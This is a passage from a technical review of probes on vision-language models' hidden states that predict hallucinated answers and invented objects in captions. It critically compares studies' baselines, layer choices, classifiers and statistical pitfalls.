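Kogilathota and colleagues do not report results from training on five benchmarks and testing on the sixth, which would show how much of the AUROC depends on the probe having seen the same kinds of question before. They also do not report a text-only baseline, which would show how close a classifier trained on the question alone, without the image or the vision-language model, gets to the probe's performance.

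*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) applies the question-only control to text models. It uses a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold much factual knowledge. A classifier given only the encoder's representation of the question predicted Llama 3 8B's errors with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

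On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the question-only classifier scored 0.83 and a probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.89. On questions from subject areas absent from the training set, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70. Most of the original result could therefore be obtained from the question alone, but the hidden states did contain additional information. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) also found in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* that probes on text models could work before generation but still transfer poorly to substantially different datasets.

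With images, such controls have given mixed results. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) tests question-only and image-only probes on spotting unanswerable visual questions. Both performed close to chance on the UNK-VQA dataset, but on one category of the MMIVQD dataset, the image-only probe was right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A signal that comes from the input can still be useful, because some questions are hard for every model. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) predicted the errors of GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku without access to their hidden states or answers. They gave the same image and question to a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and trained a classifier on that model's final hidden state and 22 measures of its uncertainty. The classifier's AUROC was 0.79 to 0.81 for the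 three models.

All of those questions came from one benchmark, A-OKVQA, so recognising the benchmark can't explain the result. Some of the signal must reflect the question's difficulty rather than anything particular to the model answering it. That's fine for deciding when to refuse, as long as the signal persists on new questions.

Much less signal remained in an experiment that held difficulty roughly constant. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models a grid of cards and asked them to pick a set that met a budget and several other constraints. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave a valid answer to 99.75% of the two-card puzzles and 5.75% of the eight-card ones. A probe trained on puzzles of every size could score well just by detecting the number of cards, so Dai and colleagues evaluated each size separately.

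In puzzles with eight cards, linear probes at the last query token predicted whether the answer would be valid with AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.61 across four models. Probes at the same position were somewhat better at identifying which cards belonged to the solution, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73. Each model solved only 23 to 50 of the 400 puzzles, and the errors were failures to combine facts rather than invented objects. The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to object hallucination, but it is a good reason to want AUROCs for questions of similar difficulty.

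### Refusing the risky questions

Kogilathota and colleagues also made a preliminary estimate of the effect of having a model refuse to answer whenever the probe's output passed a threshold. They tried nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one with the highest F1 for each model. For every model except FastVLM-7B, the probe on the last query token caught 57% to 80% of hallucinations, and 49% to 57% of its flags were correct. Roughly half of the refusals would therefore withhold an answer that contained no hallucination.

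Probe F1 was highest for Molmo-7B, which hallucinated on about 127 of every 1,000 questions. The probe would block 188 of those 1,000 questions, including 102 that the model would have hallucinated on and 86 that it would have answered correctly. About 25 of the remaining 812 answers would be hallucinations, which would lower the hallucination rate from 12.7% to 3.1%.

That would be a worthwhile trade in some settings, but the estimate is probably a little optimistic. Kogilathota and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test questions they used to report the results. The test questions also came from the same mix of benchmarks as the training questions, whereas real users' questions would not. They suggest sending risky questions to a stronger model instead of refusing them, but didn't test this.

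Running the probe took 10 to 15 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, which the researchers put at under 1% of the time needed to process the prompt and generate 100 tokens. But most of their questions need only "yes" or "no", so an early refusal saves almost nothing, because the model has already done most of the computation by processing the image and the question.

### Reading the scores for the first token

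In earlier work, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (*The First to Know*, 2024) trained linear probes on the scores that a model computes for the first token of its answer. LLaVA computes 32,000 of these scores, one for each token in its vocabulary.

The scores contain no information that the last query token lacks. The model computes them by multiplying that token's final hidden state $h$ (after a normalisation step) by a matrix $U$. If a linear probe gives the scores weights $v$, its output before the constant is

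$$v \cdot (Uh) = (U^{\top}v) \cdot h$$

which is also a linear probe on $h$. Training with 32,000 weights instead of 4,096 can still arrive at a different solution. The practical advantage is that the probe needs access only to the output scores, not to the layers inside.

Zhao and colleagues mostly used the probes to classify prompts, not to predict wrong answers. One task was to spot unanswerable questions in VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. The others were to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful content, and deceptive questions such as "What are the three cats doing?" about a picture of two cats. They compared the results for LLaVA with linear probes on CLIP, which supplies LLaVA's image encoder but doesn't generate answers:

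| Input to the probe | Unanswerable questions | Jailbreaks | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image only | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| CLIP, text only | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| CLIP, image and text | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA's first-token scores | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The deceptive questions should be impossible to identify from the text alone, since a question about three cats is deceptive only if the image doesn't show three cats. The text-only probe nevertheless reached 0.92. Zhao and colleagues concluded that their datasets were probably biased, since the jailbreak prompts, for example, often contained phrases such as "without leaving a trace". They recommend using pairs of similar questions about one image, where only one question has an answer. The same design would suit error prediction, using pairs of similar questions where the model gets one right and the other wrong.

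They also trained a probe to answer POPE's questions itself. With labelled questions about 1,000 images, it raised LLaVA's accuracy from 87.0% to 90.2% in the random setting and from 83.7% to 85.3% in the adversarial one. With only 100 images, adversarial accuracy fell to 82.8%. These changes are modest, and they measure the probe's accuracy at answering questions rather than at predicting LLaVA's mistakes.

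### Combining several tokens

In the three prompt-classification tasks, the scores for the second and later tokens were less useful than those for the first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model loses information about the problem as it continues its response. Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, argue that some errors become detectable only after several tokens. Their method, Multi-Token Reliability Estimation (MTRE), uses the scores for up to the first ten tokens.

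A classifier turns the scores at each token $\ell$ into a probability $p_\ell$ that the response is reliable. MTRE then adds up the log-odds over the first $k$ tokens:

$$\Lambda^{(k)} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\log\frac{p_\ell}{1-p_\ell}$$

It accepts the response if the total is zero or more. For example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 contribute −0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, for a total of 1.83. That corresponds to a probability of 0.86, even though the first token alone would have led to rejection.

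The sum treats the tokens as independent evidence. Neighbouring tokens in a sentence aren't independent, so MTRE can count the same evidence several times and be overconfident. This doesn't necessarily make its ranking of responses less accurate.

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared MTRE with a linear probe on the first token, using four models of about 7 billion parameters. The AUROCs are averages over the four:

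| Task | First token | Up to ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a deceptive question | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Predict whether a count of overlapping circles is right | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Predict whether a count of overlapping triangles is right | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Predict whether a count of line intersections is right | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Predict whether a MathVista answer is right | 0.71 | 0.71 |

MTRE also did better at predicting whether a model's judgement of its own earlier answer was correct. On LLaVA-7B's judgements of its MathVista answers, AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Zollicoffer and colleagues report an overall gain of 9.4 points over the first-token probe, but the benefit clearly depends on the task.

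The gains in counting make sense if a model writes answers like "There are four circles". The first token would be "There" whatever the number, so a later position could be more informative. But by the time MTRE uses that position, the model has already written the number. On short answers, MTRE therefore checks a response that is complete or nearly complete.

The counting tests are also rather artificial. Each picture of circles or triangles contained either three or four shapes. If a model answered "three" almost every time, a probe could predict its errors by detecting whether the picture contained three shapes or four.

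### Short answers and long captions

For a yes/no question, "before generation" usually means just before the model writes its answer. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the hidden state at the last query token already determines that answer, so a probe on that token can use the answer as evidence. For example, if a model answers "yes" too often, an upcoming "yes" suggests a possible error.

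If the model samples its tokens at random, the same hidden state can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so a probe can predict only the risk of an error. Suppose half of the questions carry a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk. Even a probe that predicted each risk exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.74, because which answers turn out wrong also depends on chance. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trains text-model probes to predict this risk over the model's possible answers, instead of whether one sampled answer was wrong. Producing these training targets is resource-intensive, so the paper uses only SQuAD's validation set of 10,570 questions, not the full dataset of more than 100,000.

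Errors in long captions are also harder to predict in advance. The prompt may be "Describe this image" for every photograph, and the last query token directly determines only the scores for the first word, which may be just "The". Whether the caption mentions a bench 60 words later also depends on the words in between. If the model samples its words, one caption may mention the bench and another from the same starting point may omit it.

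A single warning for the whole caption would also go off too often to be useful. If each object mention independently has a 15% chance of being hallucinated, a caption with ten mentions has an 80% chance of containing at least one hallucination. Kogilathota and colleagues tested mostly short-answer questions, so their results don't show how well a probe could predict errors in long captions. Identifying the invented bench requires a hidden state from much later in the caption, close to the word "bench".

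## Flagging an object as it is about to be named

When a model writes "The woman is sitting on a bench", a probe can read the hidden state at "a", which the model uses to pick "bench", or the state at "bench", which exists only once the model has written the word. If the tokenizer splits an object's name into several pieces, the probe can also read the state at the last piece or average the states at all of them.

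### Before the word or at the word

A model that samples its words might continue "sitting on a" with "wall" on one run and "bench" on another. The hidden state at "a" is the same in both runs, so a probe there has to give both the same score, even if the image shows a wall and no bench. At the next position, where the input is "wall" or "bench", the hidden states differ, so a probe can score the two runs differently.

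Checking at the earlier position lets the system reject "bench" before a user sees it and before any later word depends on it. One hallucinated object does seem to make others more likely. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that removing hallucinated objects from a caption's second sentence made hallucinated objects less likely in the sentences that followed, and real objects more likely.

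Duan and colleagues also argue that the earlier position saves a run of the model. The saving is small because it applies only when the system rejects an object; otherwise, the model needs that run to write the next word. A system that reads the later position can still correct the caption if it delays its output by one token. Wang and Lai do this with a linear probe on the first token of each object's name. If the probe rejects the object, the system deletes the name, bans its spellings and resumes writing from the point before the name. With the probe set to reject about 20% of mentions, hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 500 images fell from 431 to 223. The captions also lost 90 of their 1,232 real objects and took 6% longer to write.

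It is less clear which position gives the more accurate probe. In *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, Schwartz (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model read text written by other models, trained a classifier on its hidden states at both the current and previous tokens, and scored the classifier by rank correlation with the annotators' marks. Replacing the previous state with a second copy of the current one lowered the correlation by at most 0.008. Shuffling the previous states between positions lowered it by 0.049, which Schwartz takes as a sign that the previous token helps. But shuffling also feeds the classifier irrelevant numbers, whereas copying only removes information, so copying is the better test. Its result suggests that the previous state adds very little once the current one is available, but doesn't show how well the previous state would do alone.

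*TruthLens* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the earlier position. It fine-tunes vision-language models so that, just before they name an object, the probability of a token they almost never write indicates whether the object is real. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this probability had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the probability of the object token itself, which is available at the same moment. So a state that precedes the word can support good detection, but fine-tuning may have put some of that information there, and a probe on a frozen model can use only what the state already contains.

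### Names with several tokens

If a tokenizer splits "refrigerator" into three tokens, the first may not identify the object, but by the last the whole name has been generated. The first token is still the usual choice. *HaloProbe* (2026), for example, matches each CHAIR-labeled word to its first token.

The choice of token rarely matters much. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) tested an attention-based detector on three models, and the first token's AUROC was 0.003 to 0.016 higher than the last's. Wu and colleagues found that the first and last tokens were within 0.001 of each other on two models. The exception is *VisER* (2026), where the first token scored 0.86 and 0.84 on two models, and the last scored 0.80 and 0.79. Averaging over the tokens came within about 0.01 of the first token in all three studies.

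Single-token names get the same score under every rule, so these averages understate the differences for multi-token names. Also, none of the three detectors is a plain probe on a frozen model's hidden states. Still, the first token looks like a safe default, and it allows the earliest correction.

### TruthPrInt's detector

Duan and colleagues read the hidden state one token before the object, at layer 16, in the middle of the language model. They chose this token to get an early warning, and because they expected a probe there to learn the general conditions under which hallucinations occur rather than particular object names. They don't report a comparison with the object's own token, so it isn't clear how much accuracy they lose by reading the earlier one.

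Duan and colleagues count a token as an object token if it completes a noun. When a noun is three tokens long, the state "one token ahead" is therefore the state at the second token, after the model has already written most of the name.

The detector is a three-layer network with about 530,000 weights. It reduces the 4,096 numbers in a MiniGPT-4 hidden state to 128, then 64, then one. Training used 80% of the 2,716 MiniGPT-4 states in each class, and validation used the other 20%.

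The detector's overall accuracy was modest. When it flagged the higher-scoring half of the validation states, it got more than 20% of them wrong. Its highest scores were much more reliable. At a threshold that flagged 1% of correct mentions, it flagged nearly 20% of hallucinated ones.

### What a ratio of 20 means in a caption

Suppose 100 of 1,000 object mentions are hallucinated, which is roughly the base rate for MiniGPT-4. The strict threshold catches 20 of the 100 hallucinations and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 real objects. Its precision is therefore 69% (20 of 29 flags), and it misses the other 80 hallucinations.

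A second threshold flags the higher-scoring half of a balanced set. It produces as many false alarms as misses, so at an error rate of 20% it would catch 80% of hallucinations and flag 20% of correct mentions. The actual error rate was above 20%, so the right-hand column is a best case.

| Out of 1,000 mentions, 100 of them hallucinated | Strict threshold | Looser threshold, at best |
|---|---|---|
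| Hallucinations caught | 20 | 80 |
| Hallucinations missed | 80 | 20 |
| Real objects flagged | 9 | 180 |
| Precision | 69% | 31% |
| Hallucination rate among mentions not flagged | 8.2% | 2.7% |

For any base rate $\pi$, the odds that a flag is right are

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With a ratio of 20, precision would be 78% at the lowest base rate that Chen and colleagues measured (15%) and 88% at the highest (26%).

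The detector should run only where the model is about to name an object. About one in 180 of MiniGPT-4's tokens is a hallucinated object, so by the same formula, if the detector checked every token with the same two error rates, about 10% of its flags would be right. Duan and colleagues therefore use its output only before object tokens. The system has to identify the token the model has picked, and check that it completes a noun, before it can use the warning.

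The 69% precision is also uncertain. The validation set has about 543 correct states, so the false-positive rate of 0.01 is based on roughly five false alarms. With so few, the true rate could well be 2%, which would mean 18 false alarms in the 1,000 mentions and a precision of 53%. Duan and colleagues also used the validation set to choose the best version of the network, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new data.

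### Correcting a caption or certifying it

A detector that raises few false alarms but misses many hallucinations can still be useful while the model is writing. A correct flag lets the model replace an invented object, and a false alarm usually leads only to a reworded phrase or one lost detail. A missed hallucination leaves the caption no worse than it would have been without a detector.

The same detector is almost useless for certifying that a finished caption is free of hallucinations. If 10% of object mentions are hallucinated, a caption with ten independent mentions has a 65% chance of containing at least one error. When the strict threshold flags none of the ten, that chance falls only to 58%, so most such captions would still contain an error.

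*HalLoc* proposes a third use, which is to highlight doubtful words for the reader. Readers may ignore the highlights if too many are wrong, and may trust the remaining words too much if many hallucinations go unmarked. Showing the probability instead of a yes/no flag lets readers decide how much to check, but only if the probabilities are calibrated to the rate of hallucination in the captions.

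### Backing up to an earlier word

When TruthPrInt flags an object, it first tries changing an earlier word that may have led the model to it. In one example, the model hallucinates a cup after writing "including", which commits it to naming something. The system lets the model finish the sentence, then goes back to the word the model was least confident in, here "including". It substitutes the next most likely word, "such", and has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. It repeats this up to five times while the detector still finds hallucinations. If every attempt still has flags, it keeps the version with the fewest, returns to the first flagged object and uses the model's second most likely word there. Only this last step uses the early warning to stop a word before the model writes it.

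This lowered the share of MiniGPT-4 captions with a hallucination from 29.5% to 16.9%. The share also fell from 19.6% to 10.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 23.6% to 11.1% for mPLUG-Owl2. Both of these tests used a detector trained on MiniGPT-4's states and aligned to those of the other model. In a separate test on MiniGPT-4, the share was 16.2% when the model could return to an earlier word once and 15.4% when it could do so five times, so most of the benefit came from the first attempt.

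These results don't show that the strict threshold works well for correction, because Duan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 in these experiments. They don't report the resulting false-positive rate, but 0.4 is lenient for a detector trained on balanced data, so the detector probably flagged far more than 1% of correct mentions. Lowering the threshold further made captions more truthful, but they named fewer objects.

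The evidence for choosing the least confident word is also weak. Duan and colleagues argue that low-confidence words tend to precede hallucinations, but unless the columns in their table are swapped, their own measurements show the opposite. For MiniGPT-4, the lowest confidence in any word earlier in the same sentence averaged 0.39 before hallucinated objects and 0.31 before real ones. The other two models showed the same pattern.

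The broader idea that changing only the object isn't enough has better support. Wang and Lai compared going back one word with a procedure that goes further back after each failed attempt, first to the start of the noun phrase and eventually to the start of the sentence. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 100 COCO images, 40 hallucinations remained after going back one word and 9 after going further back. Going further back usually lost more real objects too. A model that has to keep the same phrase may also produce a variant of the banned word. In the kitchen caption with the invented bowl and microwave, LLaVA-1.5-7B produced "bowel" and "microwaving" before the system caught those too.

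### Filtering whole sentences

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to score every token, not just object names. Its training data were captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 2,000 images, with labels designed for scoring whole sentences.

A system could use such scores to reject doubtful sentences, but this would also remove any correct mentions of real objects in them. In the kitchen caption, rejecting the sentence about the invented microwave would also remove the mention of the refrigerator, which is in the image.

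Rejecting sentences also makes captions shorter, which by itself lowers the share of captions with a hallucination. If half of all captions contain one, and hallucinations are independent and spread evenly through the text, cutting 40% of every caption at random would lower the share to about 34%.

Shorter captions explain little of the drop in hallucination that Wang and Lai achieved by rejecting individual objects. When they set their probe to reject about 20% of object mentions, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with a hallucination fell from 50% to 35%, while the captions became only 5% shorter. On the same assumptions, shortening captions by that much would reduce the share by less than two percentage points.

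## Choosing the layers and the form of the classifier

Wang and Lai measured how well a linear probe detects hallucinated objects at different layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The probe read the first token of each object's name, and the labels came from the COCO and AMBER annotations. In all four models, it did best at a relative depth (the layer's number divided by the number of layers) of 0.4 to 0.6, which is roughly layers 13 to 19 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It did worse in earlier and later layers. Wang and Lai also tested a linear probe that needs no annotations, and it did best at the same depth.

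### Middle layers or late layers

Other studies probe different tokens, and the best depth varies among them. Tong and colleagues compared layers on questions from HalLoc, combining hidden states from the whole answer. The earliest and deepest layers did worst. The researchers chose two-thirds depth for most models and half depth for InstructBLIP.

In *HARMONY* (2025), Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues used hidden states at the question and answer tokens to predict whether short answers to open-ended questions were right. The best layers were 16 in LLaVA-7B and 22 in LLaVA-13B, both near the middle, but in InstructBLIP the last layer was best. This may not conflict with Tong and colleagues' InstructBLIP result, because they used the version built on the Flan-T5 language model, which has a separate encoder and decoder.

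Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VIB-Probe*, compared blocks of layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They read attention-head outputs, which are the vectors that each head produces before the layer combines them, instead of hidden states. One test used yes/no answers to POPE questions. The other used M-HalDetect, a set of image descriptions in which experts marked each passage as accurate or not, and about a quarter of the passages are hallucinated. These are the AUPRCs:

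| Layers read | POPE answers | M-HalDetect passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1–16 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 9–24 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 17–32 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 25–32 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| All 32 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The usual explanation for the middle peak is that the middle layers move information about objects from the image tokens to the text positions, while the last layers specialise in choosing the next word.

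The table supports the first part. Three of the blocks contain 16 layers each, so their detectors have the same number of inputs, and the block with no layers above 16 performs much worse than the other two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers have not yet fully combined the image with the text.

The evidence for the second part is less direct and depends on which token the probe reads. At the first token of "bench", the model is predicting the next word, perhaps "near", so a last layer specialised for that prediction should be a poor place to look for information about the bench. At the last query token of a yes/no question, the next word is the answer itself, so this specialisation should do no harm. The results fit this fairly well. Wang and Lai's probes on object names got worse in the late layers, while Kogilathota and colleagues' probes on the last query token still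 predicted errors well in the late layers of most models.

These studies also differ in their models, labels and classifiers, so the pattern could have other causes. A direct test would fit the same probe at every layer, once at the token before an object's name and once at the name. If the explanation is right, the best layer should be later for the token before the name.

A weaker probe in the last layers doesn't prove that the object information is gone. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the information may still be there but mixed with larger components that make it harder to find from a few thousand examples.

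In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Mann, Saravanan and colleagues compared signals of whether an answer is correct in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. The strongest signals appeared late in the computation, and probes on hidden states reached AUROCs above 0.95 in the best settings. Two measures of how attention was spread over the image had almost no correlation with correctness (0.001 and −0.012).

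The researchers also disabled parts of the models to see whether the answers depended on them. In LLaVA-1.5, disabling the five neurons that mattered most to the probe lowered accuracy at identifying objects by 8.3 percentage points. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, destroying around half of the hidden state at the layer where the signal peaked lowered accuracy by at most about one point. So LLaVA-1.5 depends heavily on a few late neurons, while the other two models have plenty of redundancy.

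Mann and colleagues link this difference to how early a model combines image and text. But they tested only three models, split two to one, so the difference could just as well come from the models' training data or language models. The experiment also measures what the model needs in order to answer, which isn't necessarily what a probe reads best.

### Choosing a layer on the test set

Researchers who try every layer on the test set and report the best one will usually overstate how good the probe is. Suppose $K$ layers all have the same true AUROC, each measurement has standard error $s$, and the errors of any two layers have correlation $\rho$. The best measured AUROC then exceeds the true one, on average, by about

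$$s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal variables. It is 1.42 for 8 layers and 2.07 for 32.

With 100 test answers, the standard error $s$ of a layer's measured AUROC is about 0.05. If all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.80 and their errors are independent, the highest measured AUROC will be about 0.90. In practice the errors are correlated, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, but even with a correlation of $\rho = 0.75$ between layers, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.85.

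Tong and colleagues chose the layer using 100 examples per layer, repeated three times, but measured the final detector on up to 1,000 examples per dataset. Noise from the smaller samples could have led them to a slightly worse layer without inflating the final score.

Mushtaq and colleagues tried every fourth layer and reported the best one in their results table. If they chose it by test score, the formula implies that their score on A-OKVQA, one of their two datasets, with about 1,100 test questions, is inflated by one to two percentage points. Some of the gains they report are no larger than that.

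Wang and Lai largely avoided the problem by choosing layers once, on a development set of 1,000 COCO and 160 AMBER images. They tested on different COCO images. The AMBER test included the 160 development images, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Keeping development and test images separate matters just as much when choosing the token, the penalty on the weights or the shape of the network.

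### Logistic regression and small networks

A linear probe trained with the loss given earlier is a logistic regression, the simplest classifier in use, but it can still overfit badly. Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, trained one such probe for each layer of three models. The input was the hidden state averaged over all the tokens of an answer, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference.

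One of their datasets, CRAG-MM, has 3,874 questions, of which they used 80% for training. That gives about 3,100 examples to fit some 4,000 weights. They compared this with first reducing each hidden state to 128 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most and discards the rest. PCA doesn't use the labels. These are the AUROCs on CRAG-MM:

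| Detector | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best layer, full hidden state | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.721 |
| Logistic regression, best layer, 128 numbers | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.818 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's three-layer network | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.730 |
| MIND, a four-layer network | 0.822 | 0.830 | 0.750 |
| Ensemble of hidden-state detectors | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.817 |
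| Ensemble that also uses attention heads | 0.849 | 0.874 | 0.818 |

Compressing the hidden state raised AUROC by about 0.09 to 0.10, more than any change of classifier in the table. Both small networks scored higher than logistic regression trained on the full hidden state, but lower than logistic regression trained on the compressed one. Azaria and Mitchell's network reads only the last token, and MIND combines the last token with an average over the final layer, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the classifier. The two logistic regressions, however, differ only in whether the hidden state is compressed.

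A stronger penalty on large weights might work as well as PCA does. Miyazato and colleagues used the same penalty for every detector, so their results don't show whether it would. Either way, a larger detector may beat a linear probe trained without PCA only because the linear probe overfitted.

### One detector per layer and head

EnsemHalDet combines many of these logistic regressions. It trains one on each layer's hidden state and one on each attention head's output, which gives 40 hidden-state detectors and 1,280 attention-head detectors for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. It ranks them on half of the validation data and keeps the best 10 hidden-state detectors and the best 30 attention-head detectors. On the other half, it builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the detector that raises AUROC most, stopping when no addition raises it or the ensemble has ten detectors. A final logistic regression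 takes the selected detectors' probabilities as inputs.

For hidden states, this gains almost nothing over the best single layer on CRAG-MM, with changes of +0.003, +0.001 and −0.001. The gains are 0.015 to 0.025 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. But each MMMU-Pro test set has only about 173 of the 1,730 questions, and the scores varied between runs by about as much as the gains or more.

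Ensembling helps detectors built on attention heads more than those built on hidden states. On CRAG-MM, an ensemble of heads raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 over the best single head, but usually only matched a single hidden-state detector. This would make sense if each head carries a small, noisy part of the signal, while the hidden state combines the contributions of many heads.

The ensemble also takes longer to run. In Miyazato and colleagues' implementation, generating an answer took 2.5 seconds, and generating it while extracting the hidden states for the ensemble took 4.6 seconds. Running the classifiers took less than a thousandth of a second.

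### Compressing every attention head

VIB-Probe feeds the outputs of all the attention heads into one network. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token, so the network has 131,072 inputs for a single token. It reduces these to 1,024 numbers, then 512, then 256. The first of these reductions alone uses about 134 million weights, so the network could easily memorise a training set of a few thousand examples.

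To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues limit how much information about the input can reach the final decision, an approach known as a variational information bottleneck. For each of the 256 numbers, the network outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. During training, the detector draws a random value $z_i$ from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and a linear layer turns the 256 values into a probability $p$. Training minimises

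$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)\;+\;\beta\cdot\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{256}\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_i^2-1\right)$$

The first part is the ordinary probe's loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\mu_i=0$ and $\sigma_i=1$ for every input, the penalty is zero, but $z_i$ is then pure noise and contains no information about the input. For $z_i$ to carry information, the network has to move the mean or reduce the noise, and both increase the penalty.

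For example, a number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds about 2.3 to the penalty before it is multiplied by $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues raise $\beta$ gradually to 0.0003, so if all 256 numbers had that mean and standard deviation, the weighted penalty would be about 0.18. This is small but not negligible compared with 0.69, the prediction loss of a detector that always outputs 0.5. The network therefore keeps information only when it lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the weighted penalty. After training, the detector uses the means without any noise.

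Averaged over four models, VIB-Probe had higher AUROCs than a probe on the last layer's hidden state:

| Test | Last-layer probe | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| AMBER questions | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| M-HalDetect passages | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Sentences in COCO captions | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Some of the gain may come from the choice of a last-layer probe as the baseline, since Wang and Lai found the last layers worse than the middle ones. More of it seems to come from the KL penalty. When Zhang and colleagues removed only that penalty, the AUPRC on M-HalDetect fell from 0.82 to 0.72 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.67 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their network, which has more than 100 million weights, was then no better overall than the simple last-layer probe, which had scored 0.70 and 0.71.

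The POPE scores should also be read with caution because Zhang and colleagues wrote both a "Yes" and a "No" answer for the questions rather than letting the model answer. A detector can do well by comparing the supplied answer with the one the model would have given, but this can't catch the model's own mistakes, because then the two answers are the same. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote all the COCO captions, so only its result on COCO tests detection in a model's own text. Its AUROC there rose from 0.72 to 0.75.

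### Measuring changes between layers

Another approach replaces the raw hidden states with a short list of summary measurements. Nath, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT++*, use 74 of them. They cover how much hidden states and attention change from layer to layer, how concentrated the attention is, how confident the model is in its words, and how often it repeats itself. One measurement compares an early layer with a late one:

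$$c=\frac{\cos(h_{\text{early}},h_{\text{late}})+1}{2}$$

The early layer is around the fifth in the language model, and the late one is close to the end. Nath and colleagues expect greater disagreement between the two layers, and so a lower $c$, when the model hallucinates. They also include $1-c$, which adds no information beyond $c$.

Nath and colleagues split each description into objects, attributes and relationships, add three measurements about each phrase, and train a three-layer network on all 77 measurements. On COCO images, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.92 across eight models, compared with 0.52 to 0.66 for the earlier HalluShift method. HalluShift gives one score to a whole response and does barely better than guessing on several of the models. Nath and colleagues don't compare their method with an ordinary probe on one layer, so the improvement doesn't show that changes between layers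 are a better signal than the hidden states themselves.

Their own analysis of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision suggests that much of the signal comes from inputs that don't require access to the model's internals. The most important input was the phrase's relative position in the description, with an importance of 0.214, followed by the number of phrases in the description, with 0.031. Chen and colleagues found that many other detectors based on internal signals also rely on position to some degree.

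How the measurements are computed may add to this. The confidence measurements, for instance, average over all generated tokens. If Nath and colleagues computed them once per description, they have the same values for every phrase in it and can't help distinguish an invented bench from a real phone in the same caption.

### Adding the model's uncertainty

A hidden state from a middle layer may not show how confident the model finally was in its words, so some detectors add that separately. FaithSCAN, Tong and colleagues' detector, takes the probability of each answer token, the entropy at that token (how widely the model spread its probability over the vocabulary), the token's hidden state and the image encoder's patch features. A small encoder reduces each kind of input to a vector $h_k$ of 64 numbers. The detector then weighs them against each other:

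$$h=\sum_k\alpha_k h_k,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j)}$$

A small network computes the score $s_k$ from $h_k$, so the weights can differ from one answer to the next. A final layer turns $h$ into a probability.

Hidden states were the most useful of the three text signals, followed by entropy, while token probability added little. Image features helped on POPE, where the errors are about objects, but gave little or no consistent gain on HalLoc's questions or on VQA v2, a large set of general questions about photographs. FaithSCAN's AUROC averaged 0.75 over three models and three datasets, compared with 0.71 for logistic regression. On HaloQuest, the set of trick questions, logistic regression was better for two of the three models.

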